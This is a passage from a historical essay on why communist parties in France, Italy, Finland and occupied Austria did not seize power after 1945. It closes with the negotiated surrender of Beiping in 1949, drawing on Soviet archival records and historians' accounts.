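The parties also had ministers. Palmiro Togliatti, the Italian party's leader, was minister of justice in 1945–46, and his French counterpart, Maurice Thorez, became deputy prime minister. Neither of their parties ran the police. In 1945 Charles de Gaulle, the head of the French government, refused to give the communists the interior, defence or foreign ministry. A communist became defence minister in 1947, but members of other parties ran the army, navy and air force under him. In Italy the Christian Democrats held the interior ministry from July 1946. Of the three countries, only Finland had a communist interior minister, Yrjö Leino, who took office in April 1945.

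Behan estimates that up to 300,000 partisans were fighting in Italy by the end of the war, many of them communists. In 1948 alone, the Italian police seized more than 27,000 rifles, 995 machine guns, 28 cannon and 5.5 million rounds of ammunition. The Communist Party had told its people to hand in their weapons, but many partisans hid them on their own initiative. The seizures are therefore better evidence of the partisans' mood than of an army Togliatti could command.

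### Stalin's advice in 1944

In early 1944 Allied troops held southern Italy and the Germans held the rest. Hardly any anti-fascist party supported the king's government in the south, led by Marshal Pietro Badoglio. Togliatti was still in Moscow, where he had spent much of the fascist period. On 1 March he wrote a memorandum that survives in two contradictory versions. In one, the communists would demand the king's abdication and oppose Badoglio. In the other, they would join Badoglio's government. Togliatti met Stalin on the night of 3 March and went home with the policy of joining the government.

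Some historians think Togliatti persuaded Stalin, and others think Stalin overruled him. In either case, Stalin approved the policy and stuck to it. According to *Stalin and the Italian Communists* (Pons 2005), Stalin insisted on moderation for a considerable time, and Togliatti followed his orders and tried to avoid conflicts that could lead to civil war.

In April 1945, shortly before the Allied armies arrived, partisans freed several northern Italian cities, which they then briefly governed. The Italian Communist Party then called for complete disarmament. Many members thought its parliamentary politics was a cover and that the leaders would one day give the signal to take up arms again. Behan argues that the leaders let them believe this because it kept the most radical workers in the party.

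The evidence for France is more direct. Thorez, who had deserted from the French army in 1939 and spent most of the war in Moscow, saw Stalin on 19 November 1944, the evening before he was to fly home. According to the *Record of the Conversation of Comrade I.V. Stalin* (Podtserob, 1944), Stalin told him that the communists could no longer justify the armed militia they still had from the resistance, because France now had a regular army and a government that the Allies, including the Soviet Union, recognised. He said they should turn the militia into a political organisation and hide the weapons.

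Stalin also told Thorez to look for allies, even weak ones, among the socialists and radicals. He warned that if the communists stood alone, their enemies could provoke them into a fight and destroy the party. He said they were "not so strong as to be able to club the government on its head", but if the situation changed, the forces they had gathered for defence could be used to attack. When Stalin asked how many divisions de Gaulle had, Thorez said five, armed by the Americans.

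Thorez said he had no questions, and in January 1945 he publicly supported dissolving the militia. *Stalin's hand in the French CP* (Russell 1997), an article in a left-wing weekly, describes a long debate over whether the party changed course on its own or on orders from Moscow. Thorez's conversation with Stalin largely settles who recommended the change, though French communists could see the Allied armies for themselves and may have reached the same conclusion without Stalin.

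### Out of government

In France, Prime Minister Paul Ramadier dismissed the communist ministers on 5 May 1947, after they voted against his wage policy in parliament. The Italian communists lost their government posts the same month, and the American role in their removal is well documented.

*Taking Off the Gloves* (Miller 1983) uses American records to trace how the communists lost their place in Italy's government. On 1 May the American secretary of state, George Marshall, asked his ambassador in Rome whether Alcide De Gasperi, the Christian Democratic prime minister, could govern without the left. De Gasperi told the ambassador on 5 May that he could not. But he had concluded from talks in Washington that January, and from his own ambassador's reports, that full American support depended on getting rid of the communists. He resigned on 12 May, and on 31 May he formed a government of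 Christian Democrats alone, which needed neo-fascist votes in parliament. The United States endorsed it two days later.

Neither the Italian nor the French communist party tried to regain office by force after it had to leave government. Togliatti told his central committee in July that leaving office without calling for an insurrection had raised the Italian party's standing with the middle classes. The communists in Hungary were using the interior ministry that year to force out their coalition partners one at a time, but in Italy and France the communists' opponents controlled that ministry.

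The Italian government continued to remove former partisans from positions of authority. In November 1947 it dismissed the prefect of Milan, the last prefect who had fought in the resistance. Protesters occupied his headquarters for two days but failed to get him reinstated.

### The Cominform and the strikes of 1947

Nine Communist parties founded the Cominform at a meeting in Poland in September 1947. The Soviet Union had rejected the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, and now wanted the Western parties to oppose the plan and the governments that accepted it. At the meeting, the Yugoslavs attacked the French Communists for joining the resistance late and for failing to take power when France was liberated.

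Thorez complained about this criticism when he saw Stalin again on 18 November, as strikes were spreading across France. According to the *Record of the Meeting of Comrade I.V. Stalin* (1947), Stalin took Thorez's side. He said the French communists could not have seized power in 1944, and that even if they had, they would have lost it because British and American troops were in the country. Things would have been completely different, he said, if the Red Army had been in France. He added that the Yugoslavs owed much of their success to the Red Army, and that Soviet leaders had toyed with the idea of reaching Paris.

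This is probably Stalin's clearest statement that the presence of an army determined what a communist party could do. He was also comforting an ally and excusing his own advice. But he had already based that advice, in 1944, on the strength of de Gaulle's government and its foreign backers, so he was not inventing a new reason three years later.

Stalin's advice for the future was less clear. He offered arms and said the party needed weapons and an organisation in case its enemies attacked. He disapproved of a speech in which Jacques Duclos, Thorez's deputy, had promised that workers would not be provoked into an armed rising. Yet he mocked a union leader who had declared a general strike that nobody joined, and he warned against opposing American loans too crudely. Pons describes Stalin's advice to the Italians as similarly conflicting, and sees it as a sign that he understood Western Europe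 poorly.

The French strikes involved some two to three million workers at their height. Jules Moch, the socialist interior minister, called up reservists and disbanded companies of the riot police that communists had infiltrated. The unions called off the strikes on 9 December, and the non-communists in the CGT soon left to form their own federation. Some of the strikers' grievances were about wages and food, so the strikes were not purely a political operation. They still show the importance of a loyal police force. Moch could remove communists from the riot police because he controlled the ministry.

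In Italy that autumn, the communists organised strikes, occupied factories and attacked police stations. Togliatti told a rally in Parma that he had 30,000 armed men. Miller thinks he made this boast to placate Stalin and the party's own militants. De Gasperi accused the Cominform of setting up a special committee in Belgrade to direct a campaign of violence in Italy and France. An Irish diplomatic report of 1948, printed in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, repeats the charge, but De Gasperi was fighting an election, which gave him a motive to make it.

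### American troops leave Italy

Under the peace treaty, the last American troops had to leave Italy by 14 December 1947. The few who remained were mostly support troops. De Gasperi asked them to stay until the last legal day, and they left during a large display of American ships and aircraft. About 10,000 British and American soldiers remained in the disputed territory of Trieste, next to the Italian border.

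American officials were unsure how they would respond to a communist uprising in Italy. In November 1947 the National Security Council, which had been set up that year to advise the president, ruled out sending American forces into an Italian civil war. In December officials drafted a statement threatening military intervention against a communist coup. Marshall had it softened because he thought the United States lacked the power to carry out the threat. In February 1948 the council decided that the United States should be ready to use military power in Italy if necessary.

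Miller writes that the softened statement put the communists on notice, as intended. That is plausible, but his evidence comes from American files, which are a poor guide to what frightened Togliatti. The Americans also sold surplus weapons to the Italian police and army at low prices, and later secretly sent them arms in shipments that broke American law on payment for such aid.

### The Italian election of April 1948

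The Italian communists and socialists together won more votes than the Christian Democrats in 1946. They formed the Popular Democratic Front for the election of 18 April 1948, and the American ambassador warned twice in January that the Front was heading for a massive victory. In February the Front won local elections in Pescara, and at almost the same time Czechoslovak communists took full power in Prague.

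On 8 March the National Security Council approved secret funding for the Christian Democrats and for the Social Democrats, who had broken with the Socialists over their alliance with the communists. The CIA handled the money, over the objections of its own legal counsel. By Miller's account, millions of dollars reached the anti-communist parties secretly. The rest of the campaign was public:

- Italian-Americans wrote to their relatives in Italy.
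- American officials made clear that Italy depended on American aid and might lose it if the Front won.
- The United States, Britain and France proposed to return Trieste to Italy. Moscow radio said they wanted to force Italians to vote for reactionary parties (Ashburton Guardian's *Russia Breaks Silence* (1948)).
- Pope Pius XII presented the election as a choice between Catholicism and atheism, and called on the lay organisation Catholic Action to mobilise the faithful.

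The Christian Democrats won 4.5 million more votes than in 1946 and took 306 of the 574 seats. The Front got nearly a million fewer votes than the combined total its two parties had won running separately in 1946.

Miller considers the American campaign effective. Behan also thinks the propaganda mattered, but he believes three years of moderation had demoralised the party's voters too. He points out that the left lost 14.9 percent in a sample of 141 working-class areas in the north, compared with 8.8 percent nationally. The new Social Democratic party may also explain some of that difference, because it competed for the same voters. Nobody can now separate the effects of the secret money, the threat to aid, the Church, the news from Prague and the split among the socialists.

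Italy's 1948 election is suggestive but limited evidence about persuasion. A foreign power spent heavily on changing votes, and the vote changed in the direction it wanted. But the Americans were defending a government that already controlled the police and had the Church's support, which is much easier than putting a new one in power. They could also threaten to withhold aid, so an Italian who voted Christian Democrat for fear of losing American grain was responding to economic pressure as well as persuasion.

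Even a victory for the Front might not have given it control of the state. On 8 March the council had recommended supporting any Italians prepared to make a last stand against communist domination, even at the risk of civil war.

### Three days in July

On 14 July 1948 a right-wing student, Antonio Pallante, shot Togliatti three times as he left parliament. Workers across Italy walked out as soon as they heard the news on the radio, before any leader had called a strike. Stalin (1948) expressed shock at the attack in his *Telegram to the Central Committee of the Communist Party of Italy*.

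The response was strongest in Genoa. By Behan's account, some 50,000 workers occupied the centre and captured five police armoured cars. The city's communist union leader recalled that by evening the chief of police was telephoning the former partisans' association for men to protect his headquarters, because his own had fled. The party's regional secretary did not want to take the city, and he skipped a meeting about coordinating action across the north because he did not believe a revolution was possible. He asked the prefect, the government's representative in the city, to withdraw the police while the party sent people home, and armed demonstrators nearly attacked him for it.

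In Rome, the leadership passed to Pietro Secchia and Luigi Longo, both former partisan commanders. By late evening they had rejected an insurrection. Secchia sent his brother to the Soviet embassy, and the brother reported that Moscow would not support one. Longo told a colleague leaving for the provinces to let the movement grow if it was growing and to suffocate it if it was shrinking.

The party demanded that the government resign, but had no smaller demand to fall back on when De Gasperi refused. On the second day, communist and union leaders in Genoa told their members to abandon the roadblocks. Behan stresses that police and soldiers could begin moving around the city again because the protesters let them through. In Milan the movement was still gaining strength when the unions ended the strike on 16 July. Angry workers besieged the union headquarters, and police had to protect the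 local communist leader, who had promised two days earlier that this strike would not end like the others. The official count was eighteen dead and 204 wounded.

The party leadership ended the rising in Genoa, knowing that Moscow had refused to support a seizure of power. Fear of the local police was clearly not the reason. Soviet documents published in the 1990s show that Moscow had already refused in March, before the election, when Togliatti asked through the Soviet ambassador whether the party should prepare to rise. Molotov answered that the party could use weapons to defend itself, but that it was in no position to seize power by force.

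Behan thinks a rising might have succeeded, because the Bolsheviks had taken power in 1917 with less support and the Americans were already stretched by Greece, the Berlin airlift and the collapse of their Chinese ally. But the comparison with 1917 leaves out the armed forces. The Russian army was falling apart, while the Italian army and most of the police were intact. The Italian movement was also weaker outside the north. Even a successful insurrection would have supported the claim that force decides, because Moscow's local allies would have used force to win.

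### Finland

After the armistice, a Soviet-led Allied Control Commission with a few British members supervised Finland from Helsinki. Its chairman was Andrei Zhdanov, who had worked with Kuusinen on propaganda during the Winter War. The Soviet Union also leased Porkkala, a peninsula within artillery range of Helsinki.

The Finnish communists had more of the means to take power than the Italian or French communists did. From 1946 the prime minister, Mauno Pekkala, came from their electoral alliance. As interior minister, Leino filled the security police with communists, who used it to watch and arrest political opponents. In April 1945 the Control Commission demanded about twenty people, several of them Finnish citizens, and Leino had them arrested and handed over to the Soviet Union without consulting the rest of the cabinet.

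But the Communists did not control the army, whose officers had spent most of the previous five years fighting the Soviet Union, and they never won over most of the ordinary police. The Social Democrats kept their majority in the trade unions. The Control Commission left in September 1947, after the peace treaty came into force, though the base remained.

In February 1948 Stalin proposed a treaty to President Juho Paasikivi, modelled on those he had just made with Hungary and Romania. In March Hertta Kuusinen, a communist leader, Otto Kuusinen's daughter and Leino's wife, declared that Czechoslovakia's road was also Finland's. Rumours of a coup spread, and Leino later wrote that he had warned the commander of the armed forces. The army and the Helsinki police took precautions that spring, but no coup took place.

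The treaty Finland signed in Moscow on 6 April was milder than the ones Stalin had named as models. Finland promised to defend its own territory if Germany or a German ally attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. Soviet military help would require both countries to agree.

In May, Parliament passed a vote of no confidence in Leino because of the people he had handed over in 1945, and Paasikivi dismissed him. The communists called strikes, then accepted a compromise that left the interior ministry with their alliance until the election. In July they lost 11 of their 49 seats. The Social Democrats formed a government without them and replaced the security police at the end of the year.

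In *The Anatomy of Communist Takeovers* (Hammond and Farrell, 1975), Kevin Devlin argues that "the Finnish Communists made no serious effort to seize power". Their conduct in 1948 supports him. They had known for years which ministry mattered and had held it for three years, but when parliament removed their minister, they bargained over his successor. The alert may have discouraged them, but there is no good evidence that it stopped a coup already under way.

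Finland's Communists effectively had coercive Soviet backing, because the Soviet army was across a long border and within artillery range of the capital, and it had beaten Finland twice in eight years. Finland therefore shows that a great power can have an army within reach and still leave the government alone, but not that subversion fails without an army.

Soviet leaders seem to have thought that an occupation would have changed the outcome. Djilas recalled a dinner in Moscow in January 1948 at which Zhdanov said it had been a mistake not to occupy Finland. Stalin agreed, and said they had worried too much about the Americans. Djilas published the story long after he had broken with Moscow, but the remark closely resembles what Stalin had told Thorez two months earlier.

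### Tried and failed, or never tried

The evidence suggests that Stalin told the French and Italian communist parties not to seize power, and that they obeyed. The Finnish communists don't seem to have tried either. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a determined attempt could have succeeded without Soviet troops.

These cases are still informative because of why the communists held back. Fearon's point about selection applies here, since communists may have attempted takeovers only where an army made success likely. Stalin's remarks to Thorez suggest that the French communists held back for this reason, and are evidence that Stalin, who had experience with takeovers, thought one would fail without troops. He could have been wrong, and in Italy and Finland he had other reasons for restraint, such as keeping the wartime alliance together and, later, avoiding a war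 with the United States.

The communists entered coalitions, led unions, organised mass strikes and, in Finland, ran the political police, but they did not try to seize power. None of this won them control of a state, and by the end of 1948 they were out of government in all three countries. This modestly supports the weak version of the claim.

Bulgaria suggests that Stalin's advice to be moderate did not in itself keep a communist party out of power. Vesselin Dimitrov's *Communism in Bulgaria* shows that Stalin urged moderation there as well. In 1945 he told the party that it was too early to force an opposition leader, Nikola Petkov, out of the cabinet, and some Bulgarian leaders wanted to hide his message from the party. With Soviet troops in the country, the party kept up its pressure on the opposition, and by the autumn of 1947 it had crushed it and executed Petkov. The comparison is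 only partial, because Stalin changed his advice during this period.

How firmly any of this can be stated depends on the archives, which differ by country:

- *France.* The records of November 1944 and November 1947 come from the Russian Presidential Archive and give Stalin's advice almost at first hand, though the published text of the second has gaps. They are good evidence that he advised against a seizure of power and believed that Western troops would have undone one.
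- *Italy.* The files of the Soviet embassy in Rome include its reports to Moscow, but most of Moscow's instructions remained closed when Pons (1999), in *The papers on foreign and international policy in the Russian archives*, described them. He also warns against taking what Italian communists told Soviet diplomats at face value. Agarossi and Zaslavsky (2011), in *Stalin and Togliatti*, are more confident that the party depended on Soviet decisions. They draw on reports to Stalin of Togliatti's almost daily meetings with Soviet diplomats, according to the Wilson Center's *New From the CWIHP Book Series*. Such frequent contact shows how close the relationship was, but not who made each decision. Moscow's refusal to back an insurrection in 1948 is well supported.
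- *Finland.* The archives most likely to explain why Moscow held back, including those of the Soviet intelligence services and most of the presidential files, were still largely closed when Kramer wrote. Devlin's judgement about the Finnish party therefore stands on firmer ground than any account of what Stalin intended.

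## Austria under Soviet occupation, 1945–1955

Soviet troops held eastern Austria for ten years, yet the country became an independent democracy. Its communist party was small, whereas Italy and France had large communist parties but no Soviet troops. Austria is the main counterexample to the idea that the presence of an army determines who will rule a country. It doesn't refute the strong version of the claim, which treats force as necessary but not sufficient.

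### Renner's government

The leaders of the Communist Party of Austria (KPÖ) flew home from Moscow in April 1945 with a plan that Soviet officials had helped write. Under an early draft, which Mueller (2017) describes in *The USSR and the Fate of Austrian Communism 1944-1956*, the communists would take the ministries of the interior, the economy and education, and control the police. They expected to gain power gradually. In 1944 a Soviet planner, Ivan Maisky, had estimated that bringing socialism to Europe would take 30 to 50 years.

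On 3 April 1945 Karl Renner, a 74-year-old Social Democrat and former chancellor, offered a Soviet officer his help in rebuilding Austria. Stalin told his commander to trust him. Renner at first refused to give the communists three of the twelve posts in his government, but a Soviet political officer seems to have changed his mind. Franz Honner became interior minister and Ernst Fischer education minister. Both were communists who had returned to Austria after supporting the Soviet side in the war. More than half of Vienna's provisional district mayors and district police officers were also communists.

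Renner made it hard for any party to exploit its cabinet posts. He gave every minister a deputy from each of the other two parties and required the cabinet to decide unanimously. When it couldn't agree, he claimed the deciding vote. He also brought back the pre-war constitution over the communists' protests. Soviet officers pressed him to meet communist demands, but they had a reason not to press too openly, because Stalin wanted the Western powers to recognise Renner's government.

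American, British and French troops occupied the west and south of the country. They also shared Vienna with the Soviets, although the city lay inside the Soviet zone. The July 1945 agreement, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Austria (Allied Control)* (1946), gave each commander supreme authority in his own zone but required all four to agree on matters affecting the whole country. An October telegram in the US State Department's records lists free elections by December among the conditions for extending Renner's authority to all four zones.

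### Four seats

The communists had more than 120,000 members by the autumn, and estimates of their likely vote ranged from 8 to 25 percent. On 25 November they won 5.4 percent of the vote and four seats. They owed their posts to the occupation, but it also cost them votes because Austrians associated the party with the Red Army's rapes, murders and confiscations. The party's opponents used this against it, with slogans such as "Those who love the Red Army vote for the KPÖ!"

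The Communist Party lost the interior ministry to a Social Democrat, Oskar Helmer, and kept only the ministry for electricity. Soviet officers did not overturn the election, but they ordered some communist mayors and officials to stay in office despite the result and blocked attempts to move communist policemen to the western zones.

From June 1946, the four occupying powers could veto most Austrian laws only if all four objected (Lewis 2000, *Austria 1950*), so the Soviet Union could no longer block ordinary legislation alone. Constitutional laws still needed the Allies' approval.

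The Soviet Union kept strong control of the economy. The Potsdam agreement of 1945 had given it German property in eastern Austria, and it interpreted "German" broadly, seizing the oil industry, the Danube Shipping Company and much of heavy industry. A Soviet administration, USIA, managed about 280 firms with over 50,000 Austrian workers. Managers pressed workers to join the Communist Party under threat of dismissal, and by 1954 about 28,000 of the 46,600 workers in Soviet enterprises belonged to the party, its youth organisation or its left-wing socialist allies.

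Moscow also approved at least 68.9 million schillings in subsidies for the party and for "special operations" in Austria between 1946 and 1955, which Mueller puts at about 40 million euros in today's money. In 1951 the Austrian party received $530,000, almost as much as the far larger French party. Soviet officials and Austrian communists cultivated dissidents who might split the two main parties, among them Josef Dobretsberger, a left-leaning conservative professor. He led a joint list with the communists in 1953, and the Social Democratic press nicknamed him "Professor Sovietsberger". The communist lists won 5.1 percent of the vote in 1949 and 5.3 percent in 1953, so eight years of money, jobs and front organisations had brought them almost no new voters.

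### The communists propose partition

In May 1947 about 5,000 workers stormed the chancellor's office in Vienna in a communist-inspired protest. A few weeks later, Fischer secretly told politicians from the other parties that Stalin would never grant Austria a peace treaty unless its government included more communists or other pro-Soviet ministers. This was an attempt at coercion, since a treaty would end the occupation. The talks became public just after communists had forced out Hungary's prime minister, and Austria's two main parties drew closer. The Austrian communists left the government that November.

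By then the Austrian Communist leaders feared that a treaty would take their Soviet protectors away. In October 1947 Honner and the party secretary, Friedl Fürnberg, met a Soviet official in Budapest and raised the possibility of dividing Austria, so that the party could at least rule the east. Tito seems to have liked the idea.

In Moscow on 13 February 1948, Zhdanov, who now handled relations with foreign communist parties, rejected the idea of partitioning Austria. Fürnberg argued that partition "would be the best way" if the occupation could not be ended, but he and the party's chairman, Johann Koplenig, had to back down. Zhdanov assured them that Austria would one day be in communist hands, without saying how.

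Moscow is on record as refusing the local party's request for a takeover of the area where the Soviet army stood. Mueller infers several reasons for the refusal. The Soviet zone was small and economically weak, and the West would have kept the more strategically valuable part of the country. Western Austria might also have joined West Germany, which Stalin particularly wanted to avoid.

### The strikes of 1950

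The strikes of September and October 1950 began over the price of food. Since 1947 the government, employers and trade union federation had made joint agreements on wages and prices, which many workers blamed for falling real wages. The fourth agreement, negotiated in secret, raised food prices sharply and wages by 10 percent. On 23 September the communist newspaper *Die Volksstimme* leaked the details and called on workers to reject the agreement.

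The first strikes broke out two days later in Linz, in the American zone. Many workers at the city's VÖEST steel plant were strongly anti-communist Germans from Czechoslovakia, and shop stewards from a right-wing party backed the protest. The House of Austrian History's *Austrian general strike* also describes these strikes as spontaneous.

Communists played a larger part in Vienna. On 26 September about 16,000 workers converged on the city centre, accompanied by communist shop stewards with loudspeakers. Demonstrators fought the police outside the chancellor's office, where Leopold Figl was the only minister still in the building. He agreed to meet a delegation, and communist leaders then told the crowd to go home and return to work the next morning.

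The party suspended the strike until a national meeting of shop stewards could decide what to do. According to American agents who got into the meeting on 30 September, Honner and Fischer opposed further strikes, but Fürnberg's side won. The shop stewards gave the government until midnight on 3 October to drop the agreement, freeze prices and raise pay by 20 percent.

The communists had organised this second strike, and it was much weaker than the first. Between 120,000 and 220,000 people struck at some point over the ten days, but the second strike never involved more than 50,000 of Austria's 1.5 million workers, according to a press report on Papers Past. Strikers blocked railways and put cement in tram tracks. Franz Olah, the leader of the building workers' union, helped organise about 2,000 men to drive them off and gave his union's members clubs and knuckle-dusters. The organisers called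 off the strike on the evening of 5 October.

Soviet officers helped the strikers in several ways:

- *Transport.* Strikers travelled from factory to factory in trucks from Soviet-run firms.
- *Keeping police away.* On 26 September the Soviets refused to let 1,000 Austrian policemen leave their zone to control the demonstration in Vienna. During the second strike, Austrian police could do nothing about sabotage in the Soviet sector, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Clashes In Soviet Zone Of Vienna* (1950).
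- *Wiener Neustadt.* Workers occupied the post office in this town south of Vienna on 4 October. Police cleared it the next morning, but the Soviet commandant ordered the police to leave, and the strikers went back in until the strike ended.

But the Soviets sent no troops against the government. Even their own USIA factories seem, in many cases, to have stopped for only a day in September, and managers refused to accept lost production. One Austrian minister joked that workers finished an eight-hour shift and then rode to other factories to be paraded as strikers. *Communist Call for Strike in Austria Fails* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1950) reported that by 5 October some Allied observers thought the Soviets were withdrawing their support.

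Britain, France and the United States protested to Moscow in November about the obstruction of the police, as Bevin told Parliament (Hansard, 1950). The obstruction was part of an older quarrel. In August 1948 the American diplomat Yost reported that the Allies had already discussed a proposal to limit Allied police powers over Austrians about a dozen times, without result (*The Chargé in Austria (Yost) to the Secretary of State*). Mueller cites a Politburo order to forbid Austrian measures against the strikers, but it is dated 25 October, almost three weeks after the strike ended. It is therefore evidence that Moscow protected the strikers from punishment, not that it directed the strike.

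### Was it an attempted coup?

Figl told a British minister on 12 October that the communists had planned to cut off Vienna, seize him, and force him at gunpoint to announce the government's resignation on the radio. Lewis found no proof of such a plan, and no mention of a coup in the minutes of the three cabinet meetings held during the strikes. On 5 October Helmer said the Soviets seemed to have no serious aims, because otherwise they would have taken the railway stations and government offices as well as a post office. The foreign minister, Karl Gruber, agreed and said Austria could not have stopped them if they had wanted to use force.

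Lewis concludes that the government never believed in the coup and used the accusation for political purposes. That may slightly overstate the case for Figl, who, according to American sources, asked the Americans on 26 September to intervene. Helmer and the vice-chancellor opposed calling in Western troops.

Most historians reject the idea of a coup, according to the historian Manfred Mugrauer's 2020 review of the debate for the Alfred Klahr Gesellschaft, a Viennese research society with communist sympathies. He also reports that Peter Ruggenthaler, writing after the Soviet archives opened, found no sign that Moscow had staged or directed one. Mueller has called the strikes "putsch-like", partly because Fürnberg admitted in the 1970s that the party had wanted political as well as economic change. But a party can want to weaken a government without planning to seize power, and people planning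 a coup would hardly have sent the crowd home on the first day and given the government a week to prepare. Some strikers may have hoped for a revolution, but the evidence suggests that the party was trying to take advantage of a wage protest, with limited Soviet protection.

The accusation was effective, and in this case the threat of Soviet force helped the communists' opponents more than the communists. On 3 October the government declared that Austria's survival was at stake, and far fewer people joined the second strike, although the workers had won no concessions. The government had also announced that it would not pay strikers for lost time, so the warning was not the only deterrent. Still, Lewis thinks it helped, and Soviet troops nearby made it easy to believe.

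### The State Treaty

Soviet policy changed only after Stalin's death in 1953, when his successors wanted better relations with the West. Austria's new chancellor, Julius Raab, was willing to offer neutrality in return for a withdrawal. The four powers signed the State Treaty on 15 May 1955. According to the text in CVCE's *State Treaty for the Re-establishment of an Independent and Democratic Austria*, it banned any political or economic union with Germany. This met one of Moscow's main concerns. Austria also agreed to pay for the return of most of the Soviet-held firms. The occupation troops left that autumn, and Austria declared its neutrality in October.

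### Why there was no takeover

The Soviets could build a separate administration in their zone of Germany because Germany had no central government. In Austria, a separate communist state would have meant separating the east from an elected government that Stalin had helped to create. The Soviets also learned from the Austrian election. A German communist's notes of a conversation with a Soviet official in December 1945 contain the words "elections – danger – Austria", and in April 1946 the Soviets pushed the Social Democrats in their zone of Germany into a merger with the communists.

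Western armies made a takeover of all of Austria very dangerous. But Western armies were also in Germany, where they didn't prevent a communist state in the east, so their presence alone cannot explain why eastern Austria didn't become one.

The weakness of the Austrian communists explains even less. The Hungarian communists also lost a free election in 1945, though less heavily, and Soviet backing still helped them into power. The Austrian party, with 5 percent of the vote, would have needed more help, but the Soviet army could have arrested the leaders of the other parties in its zone. It arrested some politicians, officials and journalists, and two members of the Lower Austrian assembly died in Soviet camps, but it never arrested a member of the national government.

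Low Soviet interest is probably the best single explanation for why Moscow did not take over eastern Austria. Austria mattered less to Stalin than Germany did, and Moscow didn't invite the Austrian Communist Party to join the Cominform. The occupation already gave the Soviet Union oil, factories and a legal reason to keep troops in neighbouring Hungary to guard its supply lines. A takeover would have risked these gains for a small, poor state, and might have pushed the rest of Austria towards West Germany. This explanation depends on the others, though, because Stalin might have wanted eastern Austria more if the Western armies and the common government had not made it so hard to take.

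In a comparison of takeovers, Austria should count as a failure despite nearby force. The failure does not by itself show that the Soviet army offered no real backing, but Zhdanov's refusal in 1948 is earlier evidence that Moscow was unwilling to use the army for this purpose. Austrian ministers had largely reached the same conclusion by October 1950, so the army gave the communists little leverage over them, even though it could have removed them in a day.

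## The surrender of Beiping (Beijing), January 1949

In January 1949, the Nationalist general Fu Zuoyi surrendered Beiping (Beijing's official name from 1928 to 1949) and its garrison of more than 200,000 men without a battle for the city. Unlike Austria's ministers, the defenders could not doubt that the army outside would attack, because the communists had just stormed the nearest large city.

Beiping surrendered to the other side in a civil war rather than to a foreign power, so this isn't a bloodless takeover in the strict sense. But the communists combined overwhelming force with a long and skilful effort to persuade Fu to surrender, so the case helps show what persuasion adds once force is in place. Chinese writers also treat it as a model for taking Taiwan.

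### Closing the trap

By early November 1948 the communists had conquered Manchuria. Fu commanded roughly 600,000 men, spread along the railway from Zhangjiakou in the north-west through Beiping and Tianjin to the sea. He could still retreat west to his old base in Suiyuan or ship his army south. Mao Zedong, the communist leader, wanted to prevent both.

Fu was already making tentative approaches to the Communists about peace. According to the Chinese journalist Dai Qing, whose *1948* (Dai, 2007) reconstructs the talks, Mao used these approaches to keep Fu in place. On 19 November Mao drafted a non-committal reply asking Fu to send a reliable representative, and had a front-line headquarters send it. The day before, he had ordered the army in Manchuria, which was supposed to rest until mid-December, to march on Beiping at once and in secret. His secretary planted a news story that the army's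 commander, Lin Biao, was still celebrating in Manchuria. The troops set off on 23 November, and about two weeks later they had cut Beiping off from Tianjin.

In *The Concept of Operations for the Peiping-Tientsin Campaign* (1948), a telegram dated 11 December, Mao told his commanders to surround Fu's western forces but not attack them yet. They were to cut Beiping off from Tianjin without tightly encircling either city, so as not to scare Fu into fleeing.

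The communists then took Fu's positions one at a time. They destroyed his best corps at Xinbao'an on 22 December and captured Zhangjiakou two days later. On 14 January they attacked Tianjin with about 340,000 men against 130,000 defenders, and took it in about 29 hours. They lost 7,030 killed and 19,214 wounded, and killed or captured the entire garrison. The historian Deng Zhicheng, who lived through the siege of Beiping, wrote that 200,000 defenders faced perhaps three times as many attackers, with a million civilians between them.

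### The people around Fu

Fu's daughter, Fu Dongju, was a journalist in her early twenties and a secret member of the Communist Party. She carried messages between the party and her father and urged him not to fight. According to the website Nspirement, she also gave the party information about him. The communists also had infiltrators among the Nationalist generals. With an informant in Fu's family, the communists had to guess far less about what he would accept than the coercers in Sechser's model do.

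Other intermediaries were not communists. Li Jishen, a Nationalist general who had broken with his leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wrote from Hong Kong proposing that north China declare independence under a coalition government. His letter went to a man who had once saved Fu's life. Mao's former teacher tried to deliver Fu's reply in person, but Mao kept him waiting at a headquarters in another city. In January Zhang Dongsun, a philosophy professor whom both sides trusted, escorted Fu's representative through the lines. These men wanted to save the city, its people and its antiquities, and their sincerity probably made the communists' promises easier to believe.

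The party also promised professors that it would protect their livelihoods and support their research. The Nationalists had built an airstrip in the middle of Beiping for evacuations, but most of the professors they invited to leave for Taiwan stayed.

### The talks, round by round

| Talks | Fu's military position | Fu's terms |
|---|---|---|
| First contacts, November | Manchuria lost, his own army intact | A coalition government that included him |
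| First round, mid-December | Beiping and Tianjin cut off | A coalition government, and he keeps his troops |
| Second round, 6–10 January | Xinbao'an and Zhangjiakou lost | His troops leave the cities for reorganisation, without a formal surrender |
| Third round, from 14 January | Tianjin lost on the 15th | He accepts the communists' terms for Beiping |

In the first round of talks, the communists insisted that Fu's army disarm, and the two sides made no progress. In the second, the communists offered to treat his men leniently if the army left the cities, and gave him until 14 January to answer. Fu sent his friend General Deng Baoshan to continue the talks, but the attack on Tianjin began before the two sides had settled anything.

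The final agreement took effect on 22 January. Fu's troops would march out to assigned areas and join the communist army in reorganised units about a month later. Officials would stay at their posts for the time being, and both sides would protect historic buildings. A joint committee supervised the handover, as Our China Story's *Peaceful liberation of China's Beiping* describes. Communist troops entered on 31 January.

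Fu's terms changed mainly when he lost positions. The arguments for peace were much the same in January as in November, when he was already willing to talk but expected to keep his army and remain a partner. The political situation did change. On 25 December the communists put Fu on a list of war criminals, though Mao sent him word that this would protect him from Chiang's suspicion. Chiang called for peace talks on 1 January and stepped down on the 21st, which must have made it easier for Fu to abandon him. But Chiang took both steps largely because his side had lost battles.

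Nspirement, which is not a strong source, also says that Fu Dongju hid the communists' final ultimatum under papers in her father's office. She reportedly showed it to him only after it appeared in the *People's Daily* on 1 February, and he called her a traitor. If the story is true, her father gave in without reading the harshest threat against him. The fall of Tianjin had already made the threat clear enough, and keeping the letter from him may have spared him a humiliation that could have made him refuse.

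### What persuasion added

The casualties the communists avoided by negotiating can be roughly estimated from the battle of Tianjin, where the attackers suffered about one casualty for every five defenders. At the same rate, storming Beiping would have killed or wounded some 40,000 of their troops, in addition to the losses among defenders and civilians. Fu's men might have fought less hard after Tianjin fell, so the true figure could be much lower. The communists also gained an undamaged city, which became their capital that autumn, and many soldiers they could use.

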